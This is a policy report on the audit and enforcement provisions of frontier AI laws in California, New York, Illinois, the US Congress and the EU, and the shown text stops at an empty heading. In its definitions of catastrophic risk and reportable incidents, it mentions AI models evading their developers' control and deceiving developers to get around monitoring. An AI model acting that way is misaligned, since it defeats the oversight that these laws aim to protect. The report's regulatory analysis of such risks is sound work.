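# Auditing and Enforcement Provisions in Frontier AI Safety Legislation

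## What frontier AI safety laws require, and what it means to audit and enforce them

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the largest general-purpose AI models to manage the risk that those models contribute to mass death or destruction. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Part of the European Union's much broader AI Act serves a similar purpose, and several bills are pending or in draft in the US Congress. The drafters of all these laws and bills had to decide who checks whether a company is complying and what happens if it isn't.

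The three state laws share most of their wording, so they can be described together. The overlap is partly deliberate. New York rewrote its act to align with California's within months of signing it, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### Whom the laws cover

Whether a developer is covered depends first on its model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The other two states share this definition. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The EU sets a lower threshold for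 its own presumption, at 10^25 operations.

Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. A start-up that trained a frontier model without that much revenue would have to publish a short report on the model and report any serious incident to the state, but most of the other duties would not apply to it.

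Compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

What the laws aim at is catastrophic risk, and the term is narrower than it sounds. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. That incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

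- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both parts of the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a useful explainer, lists the casualty figure and the three behaviours as four separate alternatives, which would make the law much broader than its text supports. A model that could help someone hurt ten people with a chemical weapon falls outside the definition. So does a collapse in a company's share price, because lost equity doesn't count as property damage.

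### The usual duties

The central duty is to have a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

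Frontier developers must also produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can include all this in the system card, the document companies already tend to publish alongside a model.

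Release here means making the model available to third parties, so a model used only by a company's own staff needs no transparency report. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The Californian and New York laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which they define as any of four things: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; a loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur without harm. On the natural reading, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable until it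 resulted in death or injury. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Finally, California and Illinois protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or their own managers, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan count among its few real differences from California's.

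### Disclosures, promises and outside standards

How hard it is to check a duty depends a great deal on who wrote the yardstick.

A developer meets a duty to disclose by publishing or filing something. For example, SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a new model supports. Checking compliance can be close to clerical work. It is harder to check compliance with the companion rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because someone has to know the truth to compare it with the statement. Members of the public often can't make that comparison, because developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, provided they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

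Other duties require a developer to keep commitments it wrote itself. If a company's framework commits it to running a particular biological-weapons test before every release, and it releases a model without running the test, it has violated SB 53, even though SB 53 doesn't mention the test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Californian law, defends this arrangement because companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It argues that companies should design the practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies should verify the claims. The obvious weakness is that the developer also decides how much to promise.

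Under an outside standard, a developer must meet a level of safety that somebody else set, such as the reasonable care that negligence law expects of everyone. New York's RAISE Act in its original form would have banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum explains; the rewritten act has no such ban. A developer can breach a standard like that even if it files every required document and keeps all its own commitments. But competent people can disagree about whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and an auditor would have to decide which view to accept.

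### What makes something an audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a shift from self-reporting towards independent verification, which in Illinois means a yearly audit. People in AI use the word "audit" loosely, for anything from a questionnaire to a week of trying to make a chatbot misbehave, but the word also has a stricter sense that comes from accounting.

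Suppose a furniture chain reports that it has $40 million of stock in its warehouses and that customers owe it $15 million. Investors want to rely on those numbers, so an outside accounting firm audits them. The firm needs criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the numbers are right. In this case they are accounting standards, which prescribe, for example, how to value a sofa that has gone unsold for two years. The firm also needs evidence, so its staff count the stock at a sample of warehouses, write to customers to confirm the debts, and trace invoices through to bank statements. The firm has to be independent, so it may not own shares in the chain, and its fee can't depend on a favorable result. Finally, it has to conclude in writing that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects, that they don't, or that it could not get enough evidence to tell.

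Take away the criteria and the auditor merely has views about furniture.

The conclusion also carries a level of assurance, the accountants' term for how much confidence it should give readers. A full audit offers reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, because the auditor checks a sample of the stock rather than counting every item. A review costs less, and the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd figures. It offers limited assurance, typically by stating that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. A reader who mistakes a review for an audit will trust the accounts more than the accountant's work justifies. Even a clean audit opinion doesn't mean that the business is sound, since a company with honest books can still go bankrupt.

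All of this applies to AI. The criteria would be the statute or the developer's own framework. The evidence would be test results, records of who approved a release and why, security logs and interviews with staff. The conclusion would be whether the developer complied. If the developer's framework was weak, a clean audit would show only that the developer had followed it.

A model evaluation, unlike an audit, tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers might ask a model several hundred questions about handling dangerous pathogens and compare its score with that of trained virologists. They would learn something about the model, but could not yet conclude anything about the company. An auditor could use the score as evidence, by checking whether the developer ran the test before release, as its framework promised, and whether it then did what the framework prescribes for a score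 that high. The distinction matters for reading SB 53, which requires a large developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model. This requirement concerns evaluations rather than audits, and it sets no minimum, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that third-party evaluators took no part.

In certification, a certifying body checks a product or management system against a standard, often through an audit, and issues a certificate that customers can rely on without reading a report. The safety marks on electrical goods work roughly this way. A government inspection, by contrast, rests on legal power. A food inspector can enter a restaurant unannounced, open the fridges, and close the restaurant if conditions are bad enough. The restaurant can't choose its inspector, whereas companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which is why auditing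 rules cover independence at such length.

### The tools of enforcement

An auditor can report a breach but can't punish one, so the American frontier AI laws and bills draw on six other tools to do that.

A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the state without being convicted of a crime. In California it can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but does not face them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, would count each day of a continuing violation as a new violation, so the total penalty could grow over time.

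The state collects penalties through a civil suit in which the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, must prove the breach to a court. SB 53 allows penalties only through such a suit. The Illinois act, in the final text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, does the same for its penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million. After notice and a hearing, Illinois's emergency management agency can itself impose only a smaller penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file a required registration statement or correct false information in it. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the attorney general's staffing and willingness to sue, because nobody else can collect the million-dollar penalties.

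Private suits let an injured person, or sometimes a competitor or an advocacy group, go to court without waiting for the state. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right to sue over violations. California's act lets one group, whistleblowers, sue. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. None of the three acts takes away rights under other law, so a victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

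A licence is permission that a person must have to do something legally, and a regulator can refuse or withdraw it. No state licenses frontier models. New York and Illinois come closest, by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. This is registration, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and no official judges whether the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act would license the private bodies that check the biggest developers, but not the developers.

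An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who defies one risks punishment for contempt. It can prevent harm that a penalty would only punish afterwards. SB 53 lets a whistleblower seek an injunction against retaliation, but its section on safety penalties doesn't mention injunctions. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal Attorney General seek them to secure compliance.

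An emergency order is even faster, because an official issues it and the courts review it later. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state acts includes a similar power.

### Timeline

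- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53.
- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- **19 December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, subject to an agreed amendment.
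- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amendment that rewrites the RAISE Act. The law firm Wiley sets out the sequence in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).
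- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law of its kind.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, records its referral to two House committees the same day.
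- **17 September 2026:** Eleven AI bills have cleared committee over the summer and none has reached the House floor, reports Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
- **19 November 2026:** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish an outline for another bipartisan bill, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
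- **1 January 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect in New York, and the filing requirement for large developers begins in Illinois.

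## Two bills that lost their audit duties: California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 and the first draft of New York's RAISE Act would each have required the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 with its audit clause intact, and New York's legislators deleted theirs before either house passed the bill. Both texts also included duties stricter than any California or New York now imposes, above all a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster.

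### Reasonable care in SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus some expensive modifications of existing models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the precursor to today's frontier AI framework.

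The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe the developer's tests, explain how those tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and set out when the developer would shut the model down. The clause most useful to an auditor required the developer to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise to test rigorously for biological risk would be too vague to meet that standard, but a promise to have five outside virologists spend two weeks on the finished model before release would probably meet it.

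An earlier version set a different standard. As Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized the bill that July, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This wasn't the accountants' sense of the phrase, since the assurance had to come from the developer's own protocol rather than from an auditor's conclusion. Amendments in August replaced it with reasonable care throughout. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, defended the change on the grounds that models can behave in unexpected ways, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. (Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill.)

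The two phrases could lead to different results. A developer might run every known test and still be unable to tell whether its model would help a novice make a nerve agent. It may well have taken reasonable care over its testing, but it would struggle to offer reasonable assurance.

The August amendments also gave courts four factors for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers would have made it fairly safe to follow common industry practice, but none of the four factors was conclusive, so a court could still have found that practice careless.

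Under the release ban, a developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. On its face, the ban applied no matter how careful the developer had been. The bill didn't define "unreasonable", and the four considerations applied only to judging the developer's care.

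### The audit SB 1047 would have required

From 1 January 2026, each developer of a covered model would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor would have assessed compliance with the bill's whole section on developers' duties, including the duty to take reasonable care and the release ban as well as the developer's own promises.

The auditor's report had to assess in detail the steps taken to comply and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. It also had to list any breaches the auditor had identified and recommend improvements where there were breaches. The lead auditor had to sign it. The bill did not require the auditor to conclude whether the developer had complied overall, or to state a level of assurance. An auditor could have submitted a long description that listed no breaches, and readers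 would not have known how thoroughly it had looked for them.

Developers would have had to show the auditor unredacted material wherever the work required it. The public would have received a version of the report without trade secrets, confidential information or anything that endangered public safety. The Attorney General could have demanded the full report and the full protocol, and California's public records law would not have applied to either. Calvin expected that auditors, having read the full documents, could also check whether companies were abusing their right to redact.

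The audit duty would have begun a year before the state's Government Operations Agency had to issue binding rules on auditors' independence and methods, which were due by 1 January 2027. The agency's guidance on preventing unreasonable risks was due on the same date. The first auditors would therefore have worked from "best practices for auditors" and a largely undefined idea of reasonable care. It is doubtful that an auditor can test for reasonable care even with official guidance.

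The August amendments strengthened the audit while weakening the penalties. Before them, according to Calvin, auditors would have received only non-binding guidance, and audit reports would have gone to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, rather than to the public. The amendments abolished that division before it existed, made the auditing rules binding, and let the Attorney General seek civil penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material. (The penalty clause cites the wrong paragraph for this, but another part of it covers intentional and reckless breaches, so a lying auditor would probably not have escaped.)

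For a first violation, a developer could be penalized up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. After the August amendments, however, the state could collect these sums only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If an auditor found that a developer had ignored half its protocol but no harm had resulted, the state usually could not have fined the developer. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but Calvin notes that California courts grant one only where the conduct threatens irreparable injury.

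The audit mattered because most of the bill's financial consequences applied only after a disaster or when one was imminent. Apart from the developer's own filings and reports from its employees, the audit was the state's only regular way to learn of a breach earlier. Without it, SB 1047 would have worked much more like ordinary negligence law, in which a court reviews a company's conduct after people have been hurt.

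### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

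Newsom did not reject the bill's aim. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He never mentioned the audit, so the veto gives very little indication of whether he would have accepted an audit requirement in a different bill.

The point about smaller models is serious, but the complaint about deployment settings is weaker. It suits a system that screens loan applications, where the harm depends on the use, but a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but has neither an audit requirement nor a release ban. Perhaps he thought size was good enough for deciding who must publish documents but too crude for deciding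 who faces stringent safety standards, which would at least fit his remark about basic functions.

### How New York's bill changed

Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025. The first version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) borrowed heavily from SB 1047. It required large developers, then defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, to have a written safety and security protocol that a third party could readily check. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a mass-casualty weapon or a model committing what would be a serious crime. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, apart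 from uses such as development and testing.

New York's audit clause listed the same contents for the auditor's report as SB 1047, nearly word for word. It also gave the auditor the same access to unredacted material and the Attorney General the same right to the full report. But unlike SB 1047, it required auditors only to follow "best practices", without directing any agency to write standards for them or setting penalties specific to them.

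The penalties, by contrast, were easier to trigger. The Attorney General could seek them without showing that anyone had been harmed, so failing to hire an auditor would have been enough. The maximum penalty was 5 percent of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones.

The legislature passed a different text in June. The second reprint of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the B print, has no audit clause and no section protecting employees who report dangers. It keeps the release ban, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, and the duty to record tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It replaces the percentages with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. These caps were higher than the old maximums for developers that had spent less than $200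 million training their frontier models, and lower for those that had spent more. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the cap on a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million.

The amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the whole article. *A. 9449*, the New York State Assembly's version of the amending bill, has no release ban, no free-standing duty to implement safeguards and no duty to keep repeatable test records. It cuts the caps by a further 90 percent. The legislative findings keep some of the earlier approach and include the statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section makes this a duty.

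| Text | Yearly audit | Ban on unsafe release | State's access to the full protocol | Maximum penalty, first / later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed September 2024) | Yes | Yes | On request | 10% / 30% of the model's computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | On request | 5% / 15% of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models |
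| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 and signed December 2025 | No | Yes | On request | $10 million / $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | No | No | No express right | $1 million / $3 million |

### When the audit and the release ban fell

The printed bills show that two published accounts of the RAISE Act's audit duties are wrong. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's briefing, describes an annual independent audit as part of the act that Hochul signed in December.

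The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still contained the audit clause when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025. The B print omits the clause. Open States' *A 6453* (2025), a legislative tracking page, dates that print to 9 June and shows the Assembly substituting the matching Senate bill, S6953B, three days later. So neither house passed a version that contained the audit clause.

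It is less clear which revision removed the audit requirement, because the Assembly had also printed an amended version, the A print, on 16 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* attributes yearly audits to the A print, which would suggest the requirement was deleted in June. But the entry gives the date and penalties of the bill as introduced in March, so it may be mislabeled.

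The release ban lasted longer. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) identifies the bill that Hochul signed on 19 December as S6953B/A6453B, which contains the ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes her signature as conditional on chapter amendments, which are changes that legislators promise to pass in return for the governor's approval. Her stated concern was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair description of the release ban, at least, because the bill had no criteria for judging unreasonable risk comparable to the four considerations SB 1047 gave courts for judging reasonable care.

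Much of the confusion comes from the three months between the signing and the amendments. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) said in January that it was analyzing the law as legislators had agreed to change it, since the statute as enacted still used the old thresholds. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) treated the changes as part of what Hochul had signed in December. The politicians had settled the deal by then, but the ban stayed in the statute until the amendments of 27 March 2026 repealed it. It may even have been in force for a few days. The December act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. Counting from the signing, that was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments postponing the start to 1 January 2027.

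### What New York has that California lacks

After the rewrite, most of the duties in New York's act resemble those in SB 53, but a dedicated office will supervise compliance. The new office will sit inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will enforce some provisions against large developers itself, while the Attorney General will enforce others.

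The office's own enforcement power covers registration. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, and sooner if a frontier model changes hands or the information changes materially. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half of it. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

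Large developers will also pay for the office. The department will divide the cost of administering the act among them in "pro rata shares". The act doesn't set a basis for the shares, such as revenue or computing power. California has no equivalent registration or fee.

The office must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymized information about them. It can also write regulations to implement the act. But it has no express power to inspect a developer's premises or examine its internal records, so the office's oversight depends mostly on what companies send it.

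### Finding a breach without an auditor

Suppose a developer's protocol limits access to the weights of an unreleased model to 40 named engineers. During a rushed launch, managers give access to 300 people. Nobody steals the weights, and nobody outside the company notices.

Under New York's first draft, the auditor could have requested the access logs, compared them with the protocol, and reported the breach. The Attorney General could then have sued without waiting for a theft. Under the text passed in June 2025, the company would still have broken its duty to implement its protocol, with a maximum fine of $10 million, but the Attorney General would first have had to learn of the breach. The Attorney General could demand the full protocol, which contained the promise, but the bill gave no similar right to see the logs that would show the company had broken it. An employee might have reported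 the breach, but legislators had also removed the section protecting employees who did so.

The same revision made it easier for developers to avoid clear commitments. The first draft required a protocol detailed enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The June text required only that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act, which is much vaguer. A company could write that it restricts access to model weights as appropriate, and it would then be hard to show that giving 300 people access was too many. The change affects more than audits, because courts and regulators need a clear standard as much as auditors do.

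The auditor's absence weakened the release ban even more. To enforce it before an accident, the Attorney General would have needed to show that a model posed an unreasonable risk, using evidence held almost entirely by the developer. The duty to keep repeatable test records would have helped once a case was under way, but it would not have helped the state decide which company to investigate. The ban would probably have worked mainly as a deterrent, which still has some value because a company's safety staff could have told their managers that releasing a particular model might be illegal.

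Exceeding the 40-person limit is explicitly a violation under the final act, because the Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. The June text was less clear on this. But the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and the act no longer mentions injunctions or gives the state an express right to the unredacted framework. The incident rules are also less useful for spotting trouble early. Under the June text, a theft of model weights was reportable if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but under the final act it is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

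The audit requirement that New York dropped might have been a weak safeguard. The original clause had no rules on who could serve as an auditor or how much work an audit involved, so a developer might have hired a friendly firm and published a bland report. SB 1047 would have dealt with this better once its regulations were issued. Still, even a mediocre auditor in New York would have had access to the full documents and a duty to list the breaches it found, and nobody has both under the state's final law.

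The new office could recover some of this through regulation. The act allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, including making developers send it their frameworks and provide more information after an incident. A rule requiring annual audits would be harder to defend in court, because the act's examples all concern sharing information and a developer could point out that legislators removed an audit clause from the bill in 2025.

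## The EU AI Act: audit by a regulator with power to fine

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's documents, test its model, make the developer withdraw the model, and fine the company a share of its worldwide revenue. The Commission exercises most of these powers through a department called the AI Office. New York's final law, by comparison, gives the state no express right to see a developer's internal records.

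The AI Act doesn't require regular audits of AI developers, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms hire outside auditors every year. The Commission also has no duty to examine any particular company. The amount of checking therefore depends on what developers submit and how often the AI Office decides to look further.

### Four short duties

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model gets this status if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates it. Systemic risk is broader than the catastrophic risk in the American laws. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The definition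 sets no minimum number of casualties, so a model that could manipulate millions of voters might qualify.

Article 55 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, gives the developers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
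- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The obligations in Article 55 would make poor audit criteria on their own, since the article doesn't say, for example, what counts as adequate security. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until a standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

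### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Its safety and security chapter is 40 pages long, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of a frontier AI framework, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must then assess each model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it isn't, the signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing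 or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

That commitment resembles the release bans that California and New York abandoned, except that the developer decides what is acceptable. It must still justify its decision to the AI Office in writing.

Some of the security commitments are specific enough for an auditor to check. Signatories should keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights, and review at least every six months who has access to them. They must plan for attackers such as a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. This is reasonable, but it allows the signatory to argue that a replacement is adequate when an auditor thinks it isn't.

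A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights even if nobody gets hurt, which the rules in California and New York do not cover.

At least every 12 months, a signatory must also assess whether its Framework is adequate and whether it has followed the Framework, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. This assessment covers much of what SB 1047's auditor would have examined, but the signatory does it itself. The Code mentions third-party auditors only as an option, though it calls for outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate.

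### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code is stricter about outside testing of models than about outside audits of companies. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, in addition to the signatories' own testing. SB 53 has no such requirement.

One of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published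 in July 2025.

This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product, and it shouldn't help a company whose new flagship is much better at hacking than its last one. But the Code lets developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk, and each newly assessed model can become the reference for the next. Small gains could therefore add up to a large one without any outside test.

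A developer is also excused if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite having started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The developer chooses them, but a testing firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would struggle to qualify as independent of it. The developer must give evaluators enough computing power, information and time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

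After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with minimal safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

### What a model report must contain

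The AI Office gets most of its evidence from the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory prepares before it puts a model on the market. The report must include:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, how people are expected to use it, and the principles it is meant to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
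- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an explanation of the methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safety and security measures in place, and the limits of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or, if no outside evaluator tested the model, a justification for relying on one of the exceptions;
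- a high-level account of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The random samples help a reader check a company's reported results. If a company reports that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, a reader with the transcripts can see whether the model actually refused or politely declined and then gave part of the dangerous information anyway. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

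The signatory must also report changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. It updates the report when something undermines the report's justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided that the developer sends an interim version with the main justification without delay. The report is therefore not an application for approval, and people may be using a model before any official has read why it is supposed to be safe. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess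 or reduce systemic risk.

### Who signed, and what difference it makes

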